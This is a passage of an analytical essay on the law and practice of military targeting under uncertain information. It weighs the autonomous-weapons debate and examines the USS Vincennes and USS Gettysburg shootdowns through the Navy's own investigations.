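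Michael Meier, also writing for the Lieber Institute, welcomed the revision, which he said corrected a misstatement of international law. Lawfire's *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) called it a well-intended mistake. The revision may have changed less than either reaction suggests. Lawfare pointed out that an Army legal handbook rejected the presumption for objects but still told commanders to judge every target in good faith on the available information, without speculating.

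Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, doubts that conscientious commanders ever assumed targets were legitimate without some supporting information. In a post for the Lieber Institute, he asks how much information it takes to overcome the presumption. Jurors who were told to presume a defendant innocent, but not what the prosecution had to prove, wouldn't know how to apply the presumption. The manual's standard is good faith, which normally means honesty. Corn imagines a commander who honestly believes a target is military when no reasonable commander would. The manual doesn't make clear whether this commander has broken the law. Corn thinks belief alone is not enough and objective facts must justify an attack.

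Under the manual's list of circumstances, thin evidence can be enough for one attack and not for another. The captain's information about the track is arguably more than speculation, and the crew could die during a delay. A planner with equally thin evidence about a building can usually wait, and would find it much harder to justify a strike.

### When a mistake is a crime

Breaking these rules is not automatically a war crime. Criminal guilt depends on the attacker's state of mind, and someone who honestly believes the people in a building are enemy fighters does not intend to kill civilians. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) applies this to an American attack on a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, when the insurgents were in another building. The article classes the killing of the civilians as reckless or negligent, not deliberate. The military disciplined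 16 people administratively, and nobody faced criminal charges.

A reckless person knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent one fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, disputes the claim that international tribunals' decisions have made recklessness enough under customary law. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, find significant evidence that certain mistakes are criminally culpable, and argue that both states and individuals have a duty to prevent some of them. The dispute concerns honest but unreasonable mistakes, and generally does not extend to reasonable ones.

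A mistake is likely to be unreasonable if the attacker skipped a check that there was time to make, ignored evidence against the identification, or fired on a guess when there was little to lose by waiting. JINSA's *This Is What Happens When the Basic Rules of War Are Ignored* applies a similar standard to an Israeli strike that was reportedly ordered on insufficient information. The commentary says that if the people who ordered the strike were reckless in judging the target, they deserve discipline and perhaps prosecution, though such a case would be hard to prove.

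*Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* attributes the difficulty of assigning responsibility for autonomous weapons to gaps in the law that predate these weapons, including its unclear treatment of mistakes. It argues that the state is still responsible, because a commander must authorise the weapon's use in accordance with the law.

### A circle in the definition

Horowitz and Scharre hold that an operator has enough information if it allows an informed decision about whether the attack is lawful. But whether an attack is lawful depends largely on what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available. Together, the two standards are circular, because they count the operator's information as enough if the attack was reasonable given that same information.

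The crew launching a cruise missile at coordinates have not neglected any feasible check, because none is available to them. The order comes from a normally reliable source, so they are not speculating. Their decision is therefore lawful, which makes their information sufficient and puts them in control. If they had also had a satellite photograph in which they might have noticed a playground, and someone took it away, they would still meet this test. They would meet it more easily than before, because they would have one less thing to overlook.

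The phrase "given what they know" in the second component suggests this reading. A stricter reading, stressing that operators must "ensure" lawfulness, would exclude a pilot firing beyond visual range, who can't be certain what the target is. The definition was meant to include that case, so it would fail in much the same way as ICRAC's did.

The obvious reply is that the operator isn't the only person with duties. Article 57 binds those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so a planner who never checked an old record may have broken the law even if the crew did not. Horowitz and Scharre similarly assign responsibility for each decision to whoever made it. This stops a force from escaping its duties by keeping its crews ignorant, but it doesn't always reach the person with the missing fact. In the Minab case, officials quoted in RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade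 Hegseth To Change Course* said that the US government had intelligence about the building's conversion into a school, but that it never reached the planners. Someone can also be to blame for an attack that nobody understood at the time.

Another reply is that "available" information includes more than what is on the screen. The duty to verify requires an operator to look for information, so a captain who had time to radio an aircraft and didn't can't plead ignorance of what the pilot would have said. Under the presumption of civilian status, an attacker with no information must not fire. These rules cover operators who don't look and operators who have no information, but they do little about an operator who has one plausible indication and no means of checking it.

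Decisions that a force made long before an attack partly determine what a commander can check. In early 2025, US Central Command tried to keep its 16 specialists in preventing civilian harm. According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026), it warned in a memo that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth left only a handful of people in the civilian protection programme military-wide. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) adds that he replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. A commander who later plans a strike with fewer specialists has less information, and the reasonable-commander test is applied to that smaller amount. Article 57 also requires "constant care" in the conduct of military operations, but it is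 unclear whether that covers staffing decisions made before a war.

Hathaway wants the law to consider a force's record when it assesses proportionality, the rule against causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2024). Under her proposal, a force whose strikes keep doing much more harm than it predicted would get a smaller margin of error in future. The law would then judge the force's information against what happened, and not only against what its commanders knew. Forces would also have to count their errors honestly, and such errors are far more common than people generally acknowledge, according to the summary of Hathaway's lecture in *'Mistakes' in War* (2024).

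## The case for relying on tested machines instead of the operator

Critics and defenders of current practice both want a person to judge the target, but disagree about how much that person must know. Heller, who teaches international law, doubts that the person's judgement deserves so much trust. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on his decisions, while research on bias, fatigue and fear shows that real soldiers fall short of this ideal. He expects that autonomous weapons will eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do, and thinks people should exercise their judgement before the battle.

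### Signs and intentions

Heller argues that a machine needn't be perfect at telling civilians from fighters, only as good as a human soldier. Most critics who object to the weapons because of their consequences accept this standard, but they say machines will never meet it because the task requires reading people's intentions.

Heller replies that the law mostly depends on outward signs. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, so the task is to recognise the uniform. A soldier who surrenders gains protection by giving a recognised signal, such as raising his hands or waving a white flag. If he wants to surrender but gives no sign, he remains a target. A false surrender does depend on intent, but people have been fooled by false surrenders for centuries, so it's not obvious that they have an advantage over machines. Civilians lose protection while they take a direct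 part in the fighting, and many of the acts that count as this, such as shooting or carrying ammunition to the front line, are also visible.

Heller considers a case from Human Rights Watch in which two children play with toy guns near a soldier and their frightened mother runs after them, yelling. If the guns are recognisably toys, or the mother yells the word "toy", Heller thinks a machine would do at least as well as a person. If the guns look real and she yells nothing clear, he concedes that a person is better equipped to see that it's a game. But he describes the soldier as a terrified recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently watched a friend die. A soldier in that state will quite likely make the wrong decision, despite being able to make the right one.

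The evidence about machines is the weak part of this argument. To show that they recognise clothing as well as people do, Heller cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, but recognising a uniform through dust is harder. Each step of the argument also assumes that the sensor picks up the sign that matters legally. A radar track, for instance, may not show an aircrew waggling the wings, which is the accepted way for them to surrender.

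### Officers at a simulated screen

The research on people comes closer to the captain's situation. Heller describes a 1993 study by Perrin, Barnett and Walrath, in which trained ship's officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six simulated 18-minute scenarios. They had information on radar emissions, flight lanes, airline schedules, intercepted speech, responses to radio warnings, and changes in height and speed. The order in which evidence arrived strongly affected their judgments. They recalled more of the evidence for their conclusion than of the evidence against it, and they neglected how reliable their sources were and how common each kind of aircraft was to begin with. Experienced officers did this as much as trainees.

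Adelman and Bresnick (1995) similarly found that Patriot operators were more likely to make a wrong decision if misleading information came early in a track, even when accurate information followed.

Heller also cites studies of tired and frightened people. In one, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants. In another, anxious police officers shot surrendering suspects in almost a fifth of cases, nearly double the rate of calmer officers. Training doesn't seem to help much. The US Army concluded that most remedies replace intuition with analysis, which takes time that soldiers in combat may not have.

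Few critics would deny that people make mistakes. As Heller reports them, the studies don't show that a computer given the same six scenarios would make fewer. It is also easy to blame a mistake on a bias afterwards. Heller cites one author who attributes the Vincennes disaster to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and others who attribute it to too little trust in the ship's computer. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, attributes it to too much trust in the computer.

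### Certification instead of control

Heller wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". M.L. Cummings, a roboticist and former Navy fighter pilot, proposed the idea in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). People would first certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed force would then have to prove, through rigorous testing, that the weapon can identify and engage such a target better than people would in similar circumstances. Cummings would also end American arms makers' protection from liability for accidents on the battlefield.

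Heller favors relying on tested machines mainly because of when the decisions are made. The people who program and approve a weapon have biases too, but they are rested, are not under fire, and can take weeks over a decision. That is true, but a calm decision can still be wrong. In one of Cummings's own examples, the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the planners had plenty of time but still had the wrong coordinates.

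Certification currently leaves the decision about an unidentified radar contact with the captain until a machine proves significantly better at making it. Cummings sorts attacks by how uncertain they are. A fixed, well-mapped building is a low-uncertainty target, and the Tomahawk cruise missile already passes the certification test for such targets. Moving targets that appear without warning are more uncertain. People get these wrong, as when American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, but Cummings thought in 2019 that machines were worse.

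If a machine is eventually certified, its certificate would need a rule for tracks that nobody can identify. The rule might allow fire at anything flying just above the sea at twice the speed of sound, and forbid it against anything that flies as an airliner could, unless other evidence suggests it is hostile. Writing this rule means deciding how much danger to a ship's crew is acceptable to avoid killing an airliner's passengers. A captain might have 70 seconds to make the same decision. A committee could make it openly, using test results, and could be asked to defend it. This is probably the main benefit of certification, even if the machine isn't clever.

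### Half of the casualties

Heller and Crootof both base their estimates of the harm caused by misidentification on work by CNA, a non-profit research organisation that analyses American military operations. In *Redefining Human Control* (2018), CNA argued that the UN debate on autonomous weapons had been too theoretical, and examined what had gone wrong in Afghanistan and Iraq by combining earlier analyses of operations with accounts of individual incidents. It found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, where troops aimed at civilians they believed were fighters. The other main cause was collateral damage, where troops aimed at a real military target and also hit civilians.

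In May 2011, soldiers at a mountain post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. Fighters had attacked the soldiers every day for the previous week. One of the four seemed to have a weapon slung over the back, and none wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. The four were cutting grass for their animals with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The attack that followed killed a girl and wounded four others, all aged 6 to 17.

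CNA gives no count or table for its figure of one half, and the studies of civilian harm it lists date mostly from 2010 to 2014. Heller also cites an estimate by Gregory McNeal (2014) that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Later work draws on a wider record but does not clearly replace CNA's figure. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski 2022), CNA's follow-up, drew on several thousand incidents and also covered Syria, Somalia and Yemen. In April 2026 Crootof still cited one half for Afghanistan, from a study of more than 2,000 incidents, but as a share of incidents, whereas CNA's 2018 figure is a share of casualties. The two shares can differ a lot if a few strikes kill many people.

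More importantly, these numbers only break down the harm that occurred. They aren't error rates, because they don't include how often soldiers looked at someone suspicious and correctly decided what to do. Without that information, we can't say how accurate a machine would have to be to do better than the soldiers.

Some misidentifications arose before the decision to fire. In February 2010, analysts watching drone video of a convoy in Uruzgan province reported that children were present. The report reached the drone's crew but not the ground force that decided to attack, and the strike caused 23 civilian casualties. Software that recognised children perfectly would not have helped, because the analysts had already recognised them. CNA also found that drones in Afghanistan had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of manned aircraft, despite their excellent cameras, and attributed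 this partly to a complicated chain of command and poor exchange of information. It warned that the result was specific to that time and place, but the finding is still a good reason to test the whole arrangement, including command and communication, and not just the sensor.

CNA's own conclusion was that people should exercise control throughout the targeting process, with AI helping them. It suggested machine learning to work out what normal civilian activity in an area looks like, and to improve estimates of collateral damage. Lewis and Ilachinski proposed four more specific tools:

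- one that watches the area around a target and warns if more people appear;
- one that compares the images behind a damage estimate with newer ones and flags changes, such as extra vehicles outside a building;
- one that notices when the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew had been following;
- one that recognises protective symbols, such as a red cross, which Australian forces have already tried in field experiments.

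Each of these gives a person another chance to notice a mistake, so someone who rejects Heller's conclusion could accept all of them.

### A machine with the same bad data

One objection is that a machine given poor data will make the same mistake as the operator, and Crootof adds that it will do so faster and more often. Heller blames confirmation bias for an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, as did the general who investigated it. But a computer would have had the same video, and Margulies (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that the Air Force's inspector general also found that a lack of high-resolution video played a role.

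A machine with the same poor information might still have reached a better conclusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 tracks come close to a ship, of which 10 are attackers and 990 are civilian flights. If 90% of the attackers and 5% of the civilian flights look suspicious, there will be 9 suspicious attackers and about 50 suspicious civilian flights, so a suspicious track has only about a 15% chance of being an attacker. The officers in the 1993 study neglected this kind of base rate, which here is the 1% of tracks that are attackers. A program can include it, and can give the same answer whichever piece of evidence comes first.

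But the program needs the right base rate. If war breaks out and 100 of the 1,000 tracks are attackers, the same evidence gives a chance of about two in three that a track is an attacker. Someone has to set that rate, and in the first days of a war nobody may know it.

None of this helps with a false record. Cummings writes that weapons like the Tomahawk only make mistakes when a person enters the wrong information or picks the wrong target. Those exceptions include a building wrongly listed as a target, so the weapon's reliability does not protect the people inside. Cummings can answer that the first layer of certification is meant to catch such errors, and that the people who approved the target are accountable for it. Lewis and Ilachinski's comparison of images might also catch some errors, but it would miss a building whose use changed before the older image was taken.

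### Outside the test

A test can only include situations that somebody thought of. Cummings acknowledges that engineers didn't know how to predict when an image-recognition system would misidentify something, and that a system that recognised a school bus in its normal position could fail when the bus lay on its side. Crootof recounts a test in which eight Marines got past a system trained to detect Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree. Newer systems may well detect a Marine disguised as a tree, but an enemy will look for other ways to evade them.

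Heller could reply that people also fail when surprised. Another answer is to limit where the weapon is used. CNA recommended starting with easier settings, such as under water or against missiles, and moving to harder ones with experience. This seems sensible, but it requires a reliable way to tell when conditions have moved outside the tested range. An airliner that strays into an area certified as free of civilian traffic is a dangerous case because the weapon is used there on the assumption that no civilian aircraft are present.

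Another worry is that one flaw will repeat across every unit. If one captain in a hundred would fire at a particular harmless track, only one ship in a hundred will fire, but if the flaw is in shared software, all hundred will. Captains and machines could make the same average number of mistakes over many kinds of track, but the machines' mistakes would be more clustered. Captains' mistakes can cluster too, because they share training, biases and intelligence reports. Engineers can, however, correct a software fault once for the whole fleet, whereas Heller's evidence suggests that nobody knows how to correct the captains. The software correction usually has to wait for an accident, and for a force willing to switch the system off while it investigates.

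### Comparing error rates

Much of this dispute is empirical. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, argues that whether a weapon is safer when a person confirms its targets is a question of fact, and that the answer may differ between weapons. CNA likewise wants states to compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people. It suggests that if autonomous weapons did so less often, the duty to take feasible precautions might even require their use.

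A fair trial would give the same recorded tracks, with their gaps and false entries left in, to officers alone, to a machine alone, and to officers working with the machine. It would count wrongful shots and missed attackers separately, because a weapon that never fires would avoid every wrongful shot but miss every attacker. If the officers with the machine did best, Heller would have to abandon much of his argument. If they did worse than the machine alone, those who want an operator to confirm each target could no longer defend that requirement on grounds of safety. They could still argue that it is wrong for a machine to kill, which Heller admits he can't rebut.

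Trials have to include cases where the machine is wrong and an alert person could find out. Davidovic imagines testers who distrust a correct targeting system whenever something that looks like a school bus is next to the target. The designers remove the misleading detail from the display, so the testers agree with the machine more often and the trial score goes up. But when the object really is a school bus, the display no longer includes the one clue that could have shown the operator that the machine was wrong.

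To be 95% confident that a machine fires wrongly in fewer than one case in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a wrongful shot. Most of those trials would have to be simulations, which include only the situations their designers thought of. Records of real encounters would help, if navies also kept those in which an officer had doubts, held fire, and was right.

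## Warships that misread the data they had, in 1988 and 2024

Two American cruisers have shot down aircraft that were no danger to them. USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. USS Gettysburg destroyed an American fighter over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 and nearly hit a second one. Both ships carried Aegis, which links a powerful radar to computers and missiles. The US Navy investigated both cases. Neither captain knew what he was firing at, though much of the information he lacked was available on his own ship, especially in 1988.

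### What the crew of Vincennes expected

Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships, so in 1987 American warships began to escort tankers through the Gulf. That May, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate Stark by mistake. New rules of engagement then made it clear that captains could respond before being shot at.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, lists other information and orders the crew had received. Iran had just moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. Intelligence reports warned of an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend. Standing orders classed every track that started in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". The rules required positive identification before firing, but made an exception for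 an aircraft that showed hostile intent. Another order warned that a suicide attacker would probably behave normally until the last moment, so normal behavior did little to show that an airliner was harmless.

The timetable didn't help much either, because the takeoff time fit both a late airliner and a slightly early fighter patrol. Iran Air Flight 655 was scheduled to leave Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 9:50 a.m. Iranian time but took off at 10:17. No other civil flight was due out until 12:40. On three of the previous four days, an F-14 patrol from the same airfield had begun at about 10:30.

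### Seven minutes

The ship's recordings and the crew's testimony give this sequence, with distances in nautical miles (1.85 km each):

- **10:17.** The radar detected the airliner 47 miles away at 900 feet, and the computer soon gave it track number 4131. Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for four minutes.
- **10:19.** The crew began radio warnings on the military distress frequency, and a minute later on the civil one.
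- **10:20.** A sailor received one reply in a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and "F-14" went round the ship's internal voice circuits. A shell jammed in one of the two main guns.
- **10:21.** With the aircraft 28 miles away, the ship told the regional commander that it meant to fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. He agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first.
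- **10:22.** The aircraft reached 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet. Captain Will Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from it.
- **10:23.** The frigate Sides, 18 miles from Vincennes, gave the last warning. Shortly after 10:23:45, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending.
- **10:24:05.** Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles away.

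Rogers had known about the aircraft for about four minutes. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, reviewed the investigation and thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. For most of the time Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screen in front of him was set to show them. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its working gun, and the turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks around him.

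This is still more time than the captain in the first section's example had, and the ship also observed its target for much longer. Its radar tracked the airliner for seven minutes and, as far as the investigators could tell, measured it correctly throughout.

### What the computer recorded and what people said

The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit. The aircraft's own equipment also reported its height, giving 12,900 feet three seconds before impact. The tactical information coordinator was a petty officer in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. But he was reporting that the aircraft was speeding up and losing 1,000 feet for every mile it flew, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

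At 380 knots, that would be a dive of about 32 metres a second. Crist noted that the coordinator's own console would have shown the height going up, so bad height readings weren't the cause.

The large screens showed each track's position, course, speed and label, but they could not show its height as it changed. Captain Rogers therefore got the height by voice, through an experienced air-warfare officer he had seated beside him for that purpose. The officer had a numerical read-out on the console directly in front of him but didn't check it. He later told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning people he had worked with and found reliable. The post that would normally have provided a second check had gone to a less experienced officer.

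The F-14 label came from the single reply at 10:20, which was in Mode II, a type of IFF reply that military aircraft use. No Airbus had ever left the factory with Mode II equipment. The sailor had aimed his query at the area around Bandar Abbas, and the query did not follow the aircraft unless he adjusted it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that morning were also carrying signals unusually far, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main system queried the track automatically and received only civil code 6760, which the control tower had assigned.

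A crew member then entered "F-14" into the computer. In Crist's view, that turned a doubtful reply into a positive, authoritative identification. The crew relied on this typed label and ignored accurate measurements that the computer had made, which may help explain why some writers blame the disaster on too little trust in the computer and others on too much.

Rogers also heard that the aircraft had left its route and was moving into an attack position. In fact it was inside the 20-mile-wide air corridor, about three miles from the centre. Its speed fitted a climbing Airbus, but Iranian F-14s had also patrolled at 350 to 400 knots. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

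### The unanswered warnings

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation after Crist and gave a lot of weight to the pilot's silence. The United States had instructed pilots, in a notice to airmen, to monitor the civil distress frequency, and Crowe called it significantly negligent not to do so.

The airliner's silence was weak evidence of an attack. Vincennes gave five of its nine warnings on the military frequency, and the Navy had briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft wouldn't answer there. Fogarty found that the standard wording of the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft a ship was calling. The ships had only one radio for civil air frequencies, and changing its preset channels could take an hour, so the crew couldn't quickly switch to the channel on which the pilot was talking to Bandar Abbas. The pilot made a routine position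 report at about the time Rogers turned the key. Vincennes had locked its fire-control radar onto the aircraft as a further warning, but airliners don't normally carry equipment that would detect it.

American crews in the Gulf had little experience of challenging airliners. Of the 150 challenges they issued in the month before the 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655, two were to commercial flights. Following a warship's instructions could also be dangerous. On 8 June, a British Airways flight turned when an American frigate told it to and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft.

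### A number that changed

Crowe called the misread height "by far the most puzzling mistake", and Fogarty's team never fully explained it. Some later accounts attribute it to the reuse of a track number. In these accounts, Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, and the data link between the ships then replaced this with 4131, the number Sides was using. The network later gave 4474 to a distant American military aircraft that was descending. Anyone on Vincennes who then asked for the height of 4474 would have received that aircraft's height instead of the airliner's.

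Neither Crist nor Crowe mentions this in his review. The tapes can't show whether it happened to the people who mattered most, the captain and his air-warfare officer, because the tapes didn't record what those two called up on their displays. If it did happen, routine housekeeping gave the crew a wrong record, and the coordinator was not misreading anything. It would not explain the F-14 label, though, which came earlier.

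### Fitting the data to an attack

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, to explain why the witnesses' memories differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who already believes a story rejects data that contradict it and misperceives other data to fit it. The coordinator had no doubt that an Iranian F-14 was flying at his ship and ignoring its warnings, and a fighter doing that would be expected to dive.

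This diagnosis is plausible and fits the 1993 study of ship's officers, but it was made afterwards and would fit almost any mistake that agreed with what people expected. Three other people on watch supported the report of a descent, but the investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that view independently or from hearing the coordinator. The Navy took the question seriously enough to fund later research on decisions under stress.

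The U.S. Naval Institute article argued that Fogarty's report was too cautious in saying that stress "may have played a significant role", because even disciplined forces see what they expect to see when they are under attack. Crist's objection concerned the air-warfare officer, whose performance he thought left "room for question" because a glance at the read-out would have exposed the error.

Crist and Crowe also disagreed about whether the errors mattered. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought that none of the mistakes was critical. He argued that the track would still have been an assumed enemy without the F-14 label. He also argued that an attacker can send a civil code or fly down an air corridor, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet can still attack a ship nine miles away.

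Each of these points is fair on its own, but Crowe never asks what Rogers would have done if all the reports had been right. Rogers would then have heard about an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civil air corridor, at an airliner's speed, and sending only a civil code. An attacker could have imitated all of that, but the case for firing would have been much weaker.

Senior officials were reluctant to blame the crew. President Reagan called the shooting "a proper defensive action" on the day it happened (Reagan Library, 1988), two days before the tapes left the ship for analysis. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. Crist nevertheless issued an administrative censure to one person, but a memo in another released copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report shows that the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for starting the gun battle and letting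 an airliner fly into it.

### Gettysburg: returning jets become missiles

Thirty-six years later, Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had been attacking ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles. According to Janes, the shooting happened about a week after the group arrived there, immediately after its first strike on Houthi positions.

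The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with many of the conclusions blacked out, so the public record is less complete than for Vincennes. No published timeline compares the radar data with what people said. Most of what is known comes from reporters who read the released text.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the responsible commander had not fully approved the air-defence plan and that some units never received it. The strike aircraft took off at about 5 p.m. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 until just after 9 that evening. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to say he was concerned.

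The ship's IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. Investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* said that it sometimes displayed old replies and sometimes didn't display the coded military ones. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch had changed while the jets were on their way back, and that nobody had told the new operators about the fault. They therefore had no reason to suspect the equipment when no friendly reply appeared on the screen.

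Gettysburg's crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before it fired, because its helicopter was landing. An American radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar. People on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, but two F/A-18s were still approaching the carrier. The crew tagged them "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Like a missile, a jet coming in to land flies towards the ships and loses height.

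Gettysburg fired at the first jet at 11:25 p.m. GMT. The jet's two crew members watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The ship fired at the second jet about a minute after the first, but that missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The ship's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. For almost five minutes after the first report, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire.

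In an earlier article, written within days of the incident, TWZ found it puzzling because Gettysburg had far better sensors and data sharing than Vincennes. The investigation suggests a partial explanation. Better networks give a crew more ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, but they also make it easier to assume that an aircraft missing from the network isn't friendly.

### Training, fatigue and people with doubts

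Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it directed. One officer complained that they had never been able to try something, see it fail and try something else. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor group cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is a subordinate's duty to object to an apparent mistake, loudly and repeatedly if necessary.

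It is unclear how much fatigue contributed. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the finding that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the watch's ability to understand what was happening. Those factors could include fatigue. The explicit finding about fatigue in the documents released that day concerns a different accident, in which sailors had cut corners on the carrier's landing gear.

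The most detailed account of who had doubts is unofficial. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* months before the Navy published anything, and he doesn't name his sources. He says one operator on Gettysburg received a valid friendly reply from the jet before the radar coverage was reduced. When the radar found the jet again, someone labelled it a hostile missile. According to Eyer, a second operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. He says a woman on the carrier also reported over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

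Some of this fits what the Navy later released. The investigators described calls to cease fire that people on the cruiser ignored or didn't hear, and a Navy official confirmed that the IFF software fault also affected other ships. The individual operators' stories remain unconfirmed. If they are even roughly right, at least three people knew what the jet was but didn't manage to tell the captain.

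### The "totality of information"

The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges, who had left command in January 2025. They concluded that the decision to shoot "was wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* quotes the finding that it was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The investigators also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. A fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had himself failed to assess the risks that had built up in the group.

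Investigators in 2025 held Hodges to a stricter standard than Crist had applied to Rogers. Crist supported Rogers's decision "given the facts which he had available", meaning the facts that people had told him. He didn't hold the accurate height on the next officer's console against Rogers. The 2025 investigators faulted Hodges for things he hadn't noticed, including the state of his equipment and his crew's proficiency, because he could have understood and corrected both.

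If the 2024 investigators had judged Rogers as they judged Hodges, they would have been harder on him, because the aircraft's altitude was on a console within a few feet of him. He had a better excuse than Hodges for not looking, since he was in a gun battle and had delegated the air picture to an officer he had good reason to trust. Still, the two verdicts show how much the judgment of a captain depends on whether "available" information means what he has heard or what he could have found out. It may also have mattered that the 1988 inquiry concerned foreign civilians and the 2024 inquiry concerned the Navy's own jet, though the documents don't show that it did.

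### Comparing the faults

Of the four faults in the first section, misreading best fits the Vincennes case. Information was also missing, because no American ever had proof that the aircraft was civilian. The F-14 label was wrong, and the correct altitude was on consoles but didn't reach the captain. But the false label and the false report of a dive both began when someone aboard misinterpreted a signal or a display, and the ship already had data that could have corrected either one.

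Gettysburg is harder to classify. The friendly reply was missing from the screen, and the belief that all the aircraft had landed was wrong. These faults probably became dangerous mainly because the earlier operators, who knew the IFF was broken, didn't tell the new ones. An operator who doesn't know the set is broken will treat a missing reply as evidence of an enemy instead of disregarding it.

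It is only partly true that these operators lacked information. Most of it was available to the crew on Vincennes, while on Gettysburg much of it was scattered among people and machines that failed to exchange it.

### What each view can claim

Crowe's defence of Rogers lends some support to the view that a poorly informed operator has no control. If correcting the errors would have made no difference, then Rogers was going to fire at anything that came from that airfield, flew towards him and didn't answer. He would be much like the person with the light and the button, but with three lights. Crist's reading leaves more room for control, because a correct report of the height might have stopped the launch. Rogers also held fire at 20 miles when a piece of expected evidence was missing, which suggests he exercised some judgement. On this evidence, he had some control, but the false reports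 took away much of it.

Bode and Watts's first condition is that operators know the system's weaknesses. Gettysburg's watch did not meet it, because nobody had told them about the faulty IFF. The air-warfare officer on Vincennes had what he needed to scrutinise the reports but didn't use it, so a rule that guarantees the operator an independent source would not have helped him.

Gettysburg is the more useful case for people who regard judgement on limited information as control. It shows that investigators can find such a judgement bad even when the captain sincerely believed that missiles were coming, which answers the complaint that "reasonable in the circumstances" excuses everything. Vincennes is a harder case for them because the same kind of standard excused a decision based on a false report that one glance could have corrected.

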